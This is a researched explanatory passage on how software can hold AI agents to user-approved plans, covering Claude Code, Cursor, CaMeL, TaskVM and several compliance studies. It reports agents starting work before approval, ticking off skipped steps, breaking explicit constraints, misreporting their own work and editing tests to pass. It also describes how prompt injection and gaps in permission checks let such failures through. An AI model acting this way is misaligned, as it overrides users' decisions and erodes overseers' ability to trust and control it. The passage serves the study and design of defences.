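The weakest way to hold an agent to a plan is to put the plan in its context and tell the model to follow it. Columbia DAPLab tries to do better by having the agent write the plan in a separate file, then test and tick off each step before starting the next. The group calls this enforcement, but the agent does the testing and ticking itself, so it can tick off a step it skipped. Similarly, the coordinating agent that Abdo and Brom studied could ignore its own stop rule.

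Software can also repeat an instruction so that it stays near the newest text. Claude Code's plan mode mainly worked this way when Ronacher inspected it in December 2025. The plan was an ordinary text file in Claude Code's plans folder, with no structure for other software to act on. During planning, Claude Code kept reminding the model that it was in read-only mode. But the model still had its file-editing tools, and it apparently used one to write the plan. When planning ended, it read the file back and started work.

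Ronacher found no other enforcement. He concluded that a user could get similar behaviour, apart from the plan-approval screen at the end, by pasting a fairly short prompt into an ordinary session.

### A gate before the first change

That approval screen can be more effective if software blocks all changes until the user responds. Claude Code now does this, according to Anthropic. Shell commands can also change files, so during planning either a second AI model reviews them or Claude Code asks the user about any that aren't on its list of read-only commands.

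The gate doesn't apply to terminal sessions in which the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. This may be a large exception, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that around the middle of the year, 25% of interactive sessions started with those checks bypassed.

Some Cursor users have seen its agent start work before they approved the plan. One user, using a November 2025 version, left the computer while Cursor was writing a plan and came back to find that it had begun the work. The agent said it had received a message telling it to implement the plan, but the user hadn't written one. Cursor confirmed the bug in the forum thread *AI implementing plans without acceptance*. A few months later, in *Plan mode triggers code changes*, it acknowledged that plan mode didn't reliably stay read-only, especially in long conversations.

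Paul_Baumgarten describes another failure in *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*. The agent suggested a heading for the plan and took the reply "let's use it" as permission to carry out the whole plan. Cursor later said it had fixed the problem.

These cases show that a gate also needs a reliable way to tell that the user has approved. If the model decides whether the user has said yes, it can misread a remark or act on a message from somewhere else. A button that the model can't press avoids both problems. In *Cursor ignores rules and policies*, Cursor told a user of a May 2026 version that a written "wait for approval" rule is a "soft constraint", and that plan mode blocks file changes in software until the user clicks "Build". In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Arya_Bhatt asked for stricter limits on what the agent could write, and Cursor replied that plan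 mode could now edit only Markdown files, the text format it uses for plans.

People seem to pay some attention when asked to approve a plan. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections may be requests for another draft, so the rate doesn't measure how often people find faults.

Even a perfect approval step controls only when work begins. Claude Code's approval screen lets the user choose how closely to supervise the edits that follow, but the choices are the same whatever the plan contains. Approving a plan that leaves the database alone therefore doesn't block changes to the database.

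### Permissions based on the plan

Software could block changes outside the approved plan by turning the plan into permissions. If the plan named three files, the agent could edit only those three. It might still do the steps badly or in the wrong order.

Claude Code can already restrict agents in this way. According to Anthropic, "deny" rules block an action even in sessions that otherwise skip permission checks, and one mode limits the agent to tools that the user approved beforehand. In one documented set-up, an agent working unattended can only read files and run a project's tests. The owner, or a programmer helping her, could translate the checkout plan into similar rules.

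The translation would quickly expose gaps in the plan. For example, a file was missing from the list in Anthropic's sample plan for a claims page, so strict permissions would probably have stopped the agent at the last step.

Auto mode protects against some of the same harms without reading the plan. Its second model compares each action with the user's request and with a long list of dangerous actions. By default, it blocks "production deploys and migrations". A migration is a scripted change to a database's layout, so this default would help the shop owner even if her plan never mentioned the database.

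Anthropic compared auto mode's check with human review by hiring 1,053 testers and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, but the gap is large, and it weakens the case for asking a person about every action. Auto mode still missed about one dangerous command in nine, because its check is also a model's judgement.

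### Controllers and programs

Permissions limit what an agent can do but don't make it do anything, so an agent with perfect permissions could still skip the payment tests. A controller, which is an ordinary program, can prevent this by holding the list of steps, giving the model one step at a time and moving on only when that step is finished. Oota and colleagues used this kind of set-up when they sent each task to a fixed executor.

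The strength of a controller depends on how it decides that a step is finished. If it accepts the model's report, it has the same weakness as the ticked list. If it runs the payment tests itself and reads the results, the agent can't skip the tests or misreport the results. The agent could still edit the tests to make them pass, so the test files need protection as well. Auto mode blocks one form of this tampering by default, the disabling of tests that guard security.

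A plan written as a program can also specify which results each action may use. For example, it might have the controller run the payment tests, stop if any fail, and otherwise pass the list of changed files to a reviewer. Claude Code's workflow scripts enforce an order like this, but each agent a script launches still chooses its own actions within its part of the work.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which uses a program to keep outsiders from changing an agent's plan. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them.

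Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to send a supplier the invoice that he mentioned in his latest email. An ordinary agent reads the email and then chooses its next action, so a sentence in the email telling it to attach the customer list could affect that choice. CaMeL divides the work differently:

1. One AI model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the latest email from the supplier, extracts the invoice number, fetches that invoice and sends it to the address in the owner's contacts.
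2. Separate software runs the program. To extract the invoice number, it calls a second AI model, which reads the email but cannot use any tools. Whatever the email contains, this model can only return a value for the program to use.
3. The software records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every action, it checks these records against security policies, and it can refuse the action or ask the owner.

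The instruction to attach the customer list has no effect because the program contains no step that fetches the list. Fixing the steps in advance isn't enough, because an attacker could still put a different invoice number in the email. If the program also took the destination address from the email, the attacker could redirect the invoice. The records in the third step are meant to catch such cases. For instance, a policy might forbid sending private documents to an address that came from an email.

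On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a fairly small loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Some of the loss is hard to avoid, because CaMeL cannot write its program in advance for a request like "do whatever this email asks".

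Later work applied the same idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the loss in performance was larger. These agents normally look at the screen before choosing each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues instead had a planner write the complete plan, including branches for different situations, before the agent saw any untrusted content. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. An attacker could also, without adding a step to the plan, alter what appeared on the screen to steer the system onto a branch that was wrong for the situation.

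CaMeL protects the program from outsiders, but the program may still be wrong. If the first model misunderstands the owner and writes a program that sends every invoice, CaMeL's software will run it unless a policy forbids that. The owner could catch the mistake by reading the program. Her approval would also cover more than if she approved an ordinary text plan, because the program contains the actions the system can take. But she would have to read code, and approve again if the model rewrote the program after an error.

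### Checking what changed

Another approach lets the agent choose its steps but enforces conditions on the outcome. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, object that a list of steps has no place to record what must stay the same. In their example, a project briefing is postponed by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight someone has already booked must not.

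The TaskVM prototype shows the user three kinds of information about a task. The *desired state* contains the values the agent should establish, such as a new date. The *preservation scope* lists what the agent must leave unchanged, such as a flight. The *observed state* is what the applications currently show on screen. The user can edit the first two. TaskVM counts the task as complete only if the observed state satisfies both of them.

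In TaskVM, a separate verifier that doesn't share the agent's reasoning checks fresh screenshots instead of relying on the agent's own report of success. It also requires evidence that the agent made the change, so a value that was already correct doesn't count as the agent's success. TaskVM labels actions as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable". The agent can't erase a compensatable action but can counteract it, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken announcement.

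The researchers compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents on 36 tasks. One of these agents acted directly and the other wrote a plan first.

| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Agent with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks meeting every condition | 21 | 18 | 17 |
| Average share of conditions met | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| Total running time | 5.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.9 hours |

A lead of three or four tasks out of 36 could easily be chance. Some tasks also favoured TaskVM because they required restoring an earlier state, and only TaskVM had an operation for that. The agent that wrote a plan gained no visible advantage from it. It sometimes failed because it changed neighbouring form fields while replanning, which is the kind of side effect a preservation scope is meant to catch.

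Yang and colleagues used the same AI model for the agent and the verifier, so both could misread a screen in the same way. The verifier also can't detect changes that don't appear on screen, and it protects only what somebody has listed. The owner's rule about reusing discount codes would still be missing, unless filling in the preservation scope made her think of it.

### What software can enforce at the checkout

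Software can enforce some instructions in the checkout plan almost completely, but not others. The following table lists five instructions from the plan, including the owner's correction about delivery, and adds a common request about style.

| Instruction | Possible enforcement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the database layout alone | Refuse commands that change the layout, and compare the layout before and after the work | The agent stores new information in a field meant for something else |
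| Keep the valid codes in a settings file | Check that the program reads them from that file | The agent also copies the codes into another file |
| Run the existing payment tests | Have the controller run them | The tests miss a fault |
| Write tests for valid, expired and misspelt codes | Check that all three tests exist and run | The tests check very little |
| Apply the discount to goods but not delivery | Place sample orders and compare the totals | An unusual order gives the wrong total |
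| Keep the code simple | None that is reliable | The agent meets a limit on length with code that is short but hard to follow |

The database rule is the easiest to enforce because software can detect whether the layout has changed. It still needs careful wording, because the checkout has to keep adding orders, so the software must allow new records while refusing new columns. The agent might also write a migration without running it, and the layout would then change when someone else installed the update. Comparing the layout before and after a trial installation would reveal this.

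"Keep the code simple" is different because it has no agreed test. Software can limit a function's length or number of branches, but the agent can stay within those limits and still write confusing code. A controller could pause the work until an AI reviewer approved the code, but it would then be enforcing the reviewer's opinion, which might change from one run to the next.

The delivery rule falls between these two. Once the owner writes down some sample orders and their correct totals, software can check every code change against them. These checks then enforce the rule, and the sentence in the plan mainly helps people understand the samples.

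### The costs of enforcement

Strict enforcement may stop an agent from improving its plan as it learns. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by varying how much of a running program an AI reviewer could change. In one task, the agent had to find contact details in a set of student records using at most 100 tool calls, but its program opened the records one at a time. A reviewer that could replace the program could switch to reading the records in batches, while a reviewer that could edit only the next call had to keep the slow loop.

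Agents that had to keep the current program completed 13 of 20 file-handling tasks. Agents allowed to replace it completed 15 or 16 when the reviewer was a model that reasoned at length, but only 10 to 13 when it was a fast model. In two failed runs, the reviewer found a workable replacement but then interrupted it with another revision. On 585 tasks involving everyday applications, being allowed to replace programs made almost no difference, with 416 successes compared with 414.

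Rigidity therefore did little harm in most of these tests, and freedom sometimes made results worse. But the agents could always write a new program when the current one finished, so none of them had to follow a single plan for the whole task. Also, no person had approved any of the programs. If someone had, each new program would have needed another approval or run without one.

A fully fixed plan is most likely to fail when it rests on a false assumption. If the checkout calculates the order total in two places and the owner's plan allows changes to only one, strict permissions will prevent the agent from finishing the job properly. Stopping there may be what she wants, because she can then decide what to do about the second calculation. But an agent working overnight would have to wait until she returned. The software could let it continue and report later where it departed from the plan,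 but then the plan would no longer be binding.

Precise plans also take work to write. Someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's security policies and list what TaskVM should preserve. The owner can write "leave the database layout alone" in a few seconds, but she would probably need a programmer to turn it into permissions and checks. For a small feature, that could take longer than reviewing the finished code. The effort makes more sense for rules that apply to many tasks, such as protecting customer records, because someone can write them once and keep them outside any particular plan.

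People also loosen controls that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of the rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode now ignores rules that broad, but they apply again when the user switches modes.

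## Whether agents follow their plans

Enforcing a plan is worthwhile only if agents would otherwise depart from it in ways that matter. In the largest experiment on this question, Liu and colleagues gave real bugs to SWE-agent, a program-repair agent, and compared its actions with its plan. They collected 21,120 trajectories, using four AI models and eight versions of the plan.

The standard plan had four phases: navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. Software assigned each action to a phase. Reading files counted as navigation, for example. Running a new test counted as reproduction before the first patch and as validation after it. Two researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the software's almost perfectly.

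### Scoring a trajectory

*Plan compliance* is how far a trajectory contains the planned steps, in the planned order, and nothing outside them. Liu and colleagues calculate it from three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- *Phase compliance* is the share of the planned phases that appear at least once.
- *Order compliance* depends on when each planned phase first appears. It is the largest number of phases that appear in the right order relative to each other, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
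- *Fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory combined. It falls when the agent does a kind of work that the plan doesn't mention.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures (the cube root of their product), so a low score on one lowers the overall score even if the other two are perfect.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent wrote and rewrote a test to reproduce the bug before exploring the code. It then explored, patched and validated. All four planned phases appear, so phase compliance is 1. Only navigation, the exploring phase, came out of order, so order compliance is 3/4. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The combined score is the cube root of the product of these three scores, or about 0.91.

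In another example, the agent explored the code, patched it and submitted the result without testing it. It covered two of the four phases, in the right order, so it scores 0.5 on each of the first two measures and 1 on fidelity. The cube root of the product of these scores is about 0.63. Neither this agent nor the one in the previous example fixed its bug.

The table adds an invented third case, in which an agent completes all four phases and also runs the project's existing tests.

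| Trajectory | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug before exploring the code | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Only explores and patches | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Follows the plan and also runs existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The third agent scores almost the same as the first, although running existing tests is good practice. The score measures agreement with the plan rather than the quality of the work, so even a single trivial test counts as validation.

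### How four models followed the standard plan

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small, a small coding model, completed the phases in order but added work outside them, often by running existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing, with a fidelity of 0.99, but often left phases out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance.

GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on harder bugs. It often skipped the reproduction step when the bug was easy and the report probably already showed where the fault was.

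Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the bug, by more than chance would explain. DeepSeek-V3 showed a weaker version of the same pattern and GPT-5 mini showed the reverse, but either result could be due to chance. The GPT-5 mini result illustrates how such comparisons can mislead, because a model that follows the plan mainly on hard bugs will fail in many of its most compliant runs even if the plan helps.

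### What happens after an edit

Changing the plan and rerunning the same bugs gives better evidence. It is also the closest available test of what happens when a user edits a plan, although the researchers made these edits, and they changed a general plan rather than one written for the task. The table shows results on 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports. It excludes DeepSeek-R1, which often broke down when the plan changed.

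| Change to the plan | What the agents did | Effect on bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept much of the usual routine, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly explored and patched | Fewer for every model, with only small drops for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Reproduction removed | DeepSeek-V3 left it out almost entirely, and the other two did it less consistently than with no plan at all | Fewer for every model |
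| Validation removed | Some runs still included it | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran such tests, while DeepSeek-V3 struggled to fit them in | Slightly fewer for the first two, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little else changed | Almost no change |
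| Patching moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching, while Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first | Almost no change for DeepSeek-V3, moderately fewer for the other two |
| Plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 followed it more closely, and the others about as closely as before | More for every model |

Edits to the plan clearly influenced the agents, but the agents did not always follow them. DeepSeek-V3 skipped reproduction when it was removed from the plan, whereas Devstral-small kept to its usual order when the steps were rearranged. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents putting effective workflows ahead of the prescribed order. Devstral-small may instead have been following a habit from training, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In either case, a user who rearranged the steps would not have got the order she asked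 for.

An edit to a plan can have effects unrelated to its content, as happened with DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers removed the bug reproduction step, the model wrote tool calls as plain text on 349 bugs, so the software couldn't run them. Just adding a summary at the end caused the same problem on 413 bugs. These are formatting errors rather than departures from the new plan, and the results are weak evidence of whether the plan was good.

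### Why a bad plan did worse than none

Removing one phase from the plan did more damage than removing the whole plan, probably because models learn a bug-fixing routine during training. Without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fell back on this routine, which resembles the standard plan. A plan with a missing phase partly replaced the routine, so the agents did less of that phase's work than they would have done with no plan.

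GPT-5 mini relied on validation to discover that a patch was wrong and improve it. When the plan left out validation, the model was more likely to submit a bad patch too early. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped reproduction even when the plan included it, yet it fixed fewer bugs when the plan left it out. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can guide a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't carry out every phase.

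Shortening a plan to make it easier to read may lead an agent to skip the steps that were removed. Suppose the shop owner deletes "run the existing payment tests" because she assumes any competent agent would do that anyway. If her agent behaved like GPT-5 mini, it might test less than it would with no plan at all.

Following a good general plan can also cause a failure. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had not fixed with the standard plan. Many of these differences were luck, since agents vary from run to run, and only 4 to 16 per model remained when the researchers repeated the experiment. In those cases, the agent had followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug first, written an incorrect test, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

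Compliance was 13% lower on average when the researchers repeated the comparison with SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs are harder and less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Agents often alternated between exploring and patching without reaching validation. This result rests on only 31 bugs because the models could solve few of the others.

### Plans that agents write themselves

Agents might follow a plan more easily if they wrote it themselves for the task. Oota and colleagues tested such plans, without enforcing them, on three fairly small models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B.

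Their test is stricter than a compliance score. A program discards any text in the plan that doesn't call for an action, then looks for every remaining step in the trajectory. The run passes only if all the steps appear in the planned order, though extra actions between them are allowed. In one household task, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to try two countertops before it found the mug, but it still passed. If it had skipped the cleaning, it would have failed, even if it had done everything else.

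The table gives the share of runs that passed. Each range runs from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Simulated household chores | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
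| WebArena | Using websites | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

Pass rates fall with plan length partly because longer plans have more steps to get right. An agent that carries out each step correctly 90% of the time will follow 59% of five-step plans in full, but only 35% of ten-step plans. On ALFWorld, though, the pass rate fell much more steeply. The pass rate for plans of four or five steps implies that agents carried out each step about 82% of the time. At that rate they should have followed about 17% of nine-step plans in full, but they followed almost none of the plans of eight to ten steps.

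These figures show that users shouldn't expect similar agents to carry out a ten-step plan exactly as written. The figures don't prove that agents lose track of long plans, because longer plans may belong to harder tasks and agents had at most 24 actions to finish.

Whether a run kept to its plan is also partly a matter of judgement. Two people who independently reviewed 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71. After allowing for chance, the program agreed with each person about as well as the two agreed with each other, which was not very well. Because of this disagreement, the overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

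Agents had particular trouble following hierarchical plans, which divide a task into subgoals and then into smaller steps. On ALFWorld, they followed between 1% and 11% of these plans.

### How much it helps to run the plan in software

Oota and colleagues also ran the same tasks with their executors, which enforce a plan's structure. The best executor raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 36% to 44%. Keeping the agent to its plan explains only part of these gains, so they are weaker evidence for enforcement than they seem.

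The higher figures come from trying all four types of plan on every task and reporting the most successful. When the model chose the type itself, it solved 72% of the ALFWorld tasks and about 42% of the SWE-bench tasks. Its choices suited individual tasks no better than a random selection with the same mix of types.

The type of plan also made a large difference. The table shows DeepSeek-V4's success rate with each.

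| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44% | 38% | 46% |
| Advisory plan | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| Fixed plan, run by software | 56% | 37% | 37% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63% | 40% | 39% |
| Hierarchical plan | 84% | 44% | 54% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 92% | 40% | 58% |

The fixed plan most closely resembles holding an agent to steps that a person has approved. It helped somewhat on ALFWorld, made almost no difference to bug fixing and hurt performance on WebArena, presumably because the agent needed to react to what it found on each page. Gemma, a weaker model, gained more on ALFWorld, where its success rate rose from 15% with an advisory plan to 52% with a fixed one.

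Even with the executor, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step of its fixed plan in only 1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before reaching the limit on actions. It still fixed 37% of the bugs, so it hadn't finished the plan in nearly all the tasks it solved.

The best ALFWorld result also used more computation. The agent wrote roughly three plans for each task, carried out each from a fresh start, and had an AI judge select the best outcome. To see how much the extra attempts mattered, the researchers ran the plain agent three times with the same kind of judge. In this setup, DeepSeek-V4 solved 53% of ALFWorld tasks and Qwen3.6 solved 66%. Qwen3.6 solved 80% when it tried several plans.

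Extra attempts account for about a tenth of DeepSeek-V4's gain over its advisory-plan result on ALFWorld, and about half of Qwen3.6's. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 reached 41% with three plain attempts, more than half of the gain from 36% to 44%.

This comparison doesn't show whether extra computation explains the success of hierarchical plans, which produced the best SWE-bench result. They use a single attempt but generally involve many more calls to the model. Computation can't fully explain the differences between plans, though, because on ALFWorld the hierarchical plan used more text than the search among several plans and succeeded less often. Trying several plans is also easier in a simulation, where software can restore the starting point. The shop owner could let an agent try three plans on separate copies of her checkout, but she couldn't do the same with emails to her customers,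 because sent emails can't be undone.

### Whether the plan loses its influence

Liu and colleagues suspected that agents stray from their plans partly because newer text crowds the plans out. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for this effect inside the model. They made two versions of an agent's history with the same actions and results, but only one included the request for a plan and the agent's reply. Just before each action, they compared the model's internal state (the numbers it computes from the text so far) between the two versions.

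They measured the difference as a cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. In Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over 80 ALFWorld tasks, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second, about a quarter of its earlier value. The drop was even steeper in a smaller Llama model, tested on 20 tasks.

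Mehta and Datta warn against concluding that the model had forgotten its plan. The two histories differ in length and structure as well as in whether they contain the plan, so some of the initial difference may have nothing to do with the plan's content. The agent also wrote about its plan while choosing its first action, and the researchers copied that text into both histories. After that, even the history without the plan contained some of it, which could shrink the difference even if the plan were still guiding every action.

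The pattern isn't universal either. In a smaller test on 15 tasks with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before acting, the difference grew over time to about 0.13. The tasks and set-up weren't matched closely enough to say why.

The researchers also tested what happens when software shortens an agent's history. With the full history, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs. With only its standing instructions and the four most recent messages, it succeeded in 22.0%. Adding the plan back made no visible difference (20.7%), because a plan can't replace the lost record of what the agent has seen and done. The shop owner's agent, for instance, might still have "add a discount function" in its context but not the record of which file contains the order total.

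Repeating the plan also didn't help in another test on 30 household tasks. Agents with and without repeated plans differed by at most one solved task. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that reminders helped all four of their models. Reminders may be more useful in bug fixing, which produces long error messages and gives agents many chances to get sidetracked by irrelevant files. The two teams also used different models, and nobody has tested both kinds of task under the same conditions.

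There is some evidence that newer models also follow instructions less well as they work. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports 1,650 controlled sessions with three leading models of the time. The odds that an agent followed a given instruction fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. At a steady rate, an agent that began at 90% compliance would fall to about 83% after ten more functions. The actual decline was uneven and appeared in only two of three coding tasks. It also needs confirmation, because the study was designed to test other things and the researchers noticed the decline while inspecting the data.

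Whether agents follow an instruction also depends on its content. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* found that three coding models broke explicit constraints more often when those constraints conflicted with values such as security or privacy, and as context accumulated.

### Adapting a plan and overriding a decision

None of these measurements distinguishes an agent that ignores its user from one that departs from the plan because it has learned something. GPT-5 mini lost compliance points for skipping a reproduction test on an easy bug, which may have saved time without harm. Liu and colleagues conclude that compliance should be used as a warning signal rather than maximised. They suggest that software could watch for harmful departures and respond with a reminder or a revised plan.

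It is hard to decide which departures from a plan are harmful because a plan contains different kinds of statements. Most of the shop owner's plan is the agent's early guesses about method. If the agent finds a second calculation of the order total and updates that too, it is correcting a guess and probably improving its work. Running the payment tests earlier than planned does no harm.

The rule that discounts don't apply to delivery is different, because the owner added it herself. "Leave the database layout alone" is also different, because it limits what the agent may do while it works. An agent that added a database column might produce a checkout that works perfectly, but it would have made a decision she had reserved for herself. Even with a good reason to add the column, the agent should ask her first.

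Benchmarks mostly can't detect this kind of override. They record whether the agent fixed the bug or completed the chore, so a forbidden shortcut that works counts as a success. Liu and colleagues' phases describe kinds of work and cannot represent a restriction that applies to all of them. Oota and colleagues' test checks for planned steps but allows any number of extra actions, including ones the plan rules out.

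The text of a plan doesn't usually separate the agent's guesses from the owner's decisions, so an agent reading the approved version may not know which words the owner cared about. If the plan marked the owner's edits and restrictions, the agent could better judge when to adapt and when to stop, and a reviewer would know which departures to look for first.

A plan can also look good and still be a poor guide. Oota and colleagues had an AI judge rate the agents' ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the results. The ratings had almost no relation to success on individual tasks. Most types of plan averaged above 2.4, which left little variation to learn from, but the result doesn't support the idea that an agent should follow a plan more strictly because it reads well.

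### Real projects and stronger models

The main experiments used models that were small or already old by late 2026. The strongest model Liu and colleagues tested was probably GPT-5 mini, and Mehta and Datta's main results come from Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Better models might follow plans more reliably, or they might depart from them more often because they can find better methods. Evidence from everyday work covers more capable agents, but most of it concerns instructions in general rather than approved plans.

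Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied the instruction files that developers keep in their projects for agents to read. They wrote automatic checks for thousands of instructions and applied them to 6,541 code changes by Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On average, agents followed an instruction in about 60% of the changes to which it applied. The results split sharply between instructions that agents always followed and ones they never followed.

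Some of that split arises because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change, so they could score only 0% or 100%. The study also couldn't check instructions that leave no trace in the finished files, such as "run the linter." "Run the existing payment tests" would be another example. These steps are common in agent plans, and checking them requires the agent's trajectory, not just its code.

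*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examines 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. Such objections became less common between February 2025 and April 2026. The most frequent cause was the agent breaking a constraint, which happened in 38% of cases. The agent reported its own work inaccurately in 23% and went beyond its task in 10%.

Broken constraints and inaccurate reports also made up a growing share of the problems over that period. They didn't necessarily become more common, since the total was falling. Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at following rules. The study also misses any departures the developer didn't notice or didn't mind.

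A few users complain that agents depart from approved plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found 6,623 reports of agent failures on Reddit. About 11.5% described an agent departing from the agreed way of doing the task, a category that includes leaving a plan the user had approved. People who post about agents are more likely to describe a memorable failure than an ordinary success, so the 11.5% figure isn't an estimate of how often agents do this.

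The agents in Abdo and Brom's projects did better, almost always keeping to their listed files. This is a narrow form of compliance, and it may have worked partly because "change only these files" is a clearer instruction than most plans contain.

The best evidence on recent models comes from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), which had agents build 108 computer games from scratch using GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A lead agent wrote a blueprint for each game, and a second agent carried it out. A typical game took 2.6 to 7.9 hours, depending on the model, and around 700 to 1,100 tool calls. The household tasks were far shorter, with a limit of 24 actions.

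Bai and colleagues conclude from the development logs that the agents rarely lost track of the goal. The games were still far from complete. The best model scored 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the code did what the specification required. These failures seem to come more from the difficulty of the work than from the agents forgetting the goal.

This suggests that strong agents can keep working toward a goal for hours. But an agent can pursue the same goal while replacing many of its planned steps, and may need to. The agents in this study also wrote their own blueprints from specifications of at least 2,500 words, and no person edited the blueprints before work began. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would follow a single sentence that the shop owner had changed, especially if it found an easier way to finish the checkout.

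## Whether people find the faults in a plan

An agent that follows its plan exactly will also carry out the plan's mistakes. Approving the plan protects the user from those mistakes only if she notices them while reading, and few studies have tested whether people do. The most direct test is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which analysed how 248 paid online participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks.

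### Six tasks and three faulty plans

The tasks were to exchange currency, pay a credit card bill, book a television repair, set alarms, book flights and plan a trip to Japan. An agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into a single simulated action, such as buying euros.

Before work began, about half of the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in the plan. The rest had to accept the plan as it was. Separately, about half of all participants could supervise the work by approving each action, asking the agent to try again or choosing a different action themselves. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

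Three of the plans had no faults. The other three each had one:

| Task | Fault in the plan | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | One step contains two trades, so the agent makes only the first | Split the step |
| Pay a credit card bill | The user gave only the last five digits of the card, and no step looks up the full number | Add a step |
| Book a television repair | The last step, notifying the user, matches none of the agent's available actions | Delete the step |

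### Trust in good and faulty plans

Once the plan was final, participants were asked whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers also rated every plan from 1 to 5. Trust counted as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. A group's score on a task is the share of its members whose trust was calibrated.

Scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three faulty plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on the three perfect ones. Someone who trusted every plan would have scored 0 on the faulty plans and 1 on the perfect ones, for an average of 0.50. The four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51, so the high scores on the perfect plans may not mean that people could recognise a sound plan.

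The problem is clearest in the two groups that couldn't edit, because their plans stayed as the agent wrote them. On average, these participants distrusted 13% of the faulty plans and 13% of the perfect ones, so their distrust gave almost no information about which plans were faulty. Experience with language models didn't help either, as its correlation with the plan scores was only 0.05.

The scoring has a weakness, though, because the researchers asked people about the outcome but marked their answers against the rating of the plan, and the two didn't always match. When nobody intervened, the agent paid the credit card bill correctly in 78% of runs despite a faulty plan. It got the trip to Japan right in only 6%, despite a perfect plan, because it tended to choose the wrong itinerary. A participant who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the Japan plan would have predicted the outcomes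 well but scored zero on both.

The currency task avoids this problem, because the agent always failed it when nobody could edit the plan. Only 11% of one non-editing group and 20% of the other distrusted that plan. After the agent had finished, 48% and 44% of the same groups distrusted the result. Many people who had missed the fault in the plan apparently noticed that the second trade hadn't happened.

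This supports the view that people judge results better than plans, but about half still accepted a result with a trade missing. In the trip task, roughly two-thirds of the people who could neither edit nor supervise accepted an itinerary that didn't match the request.

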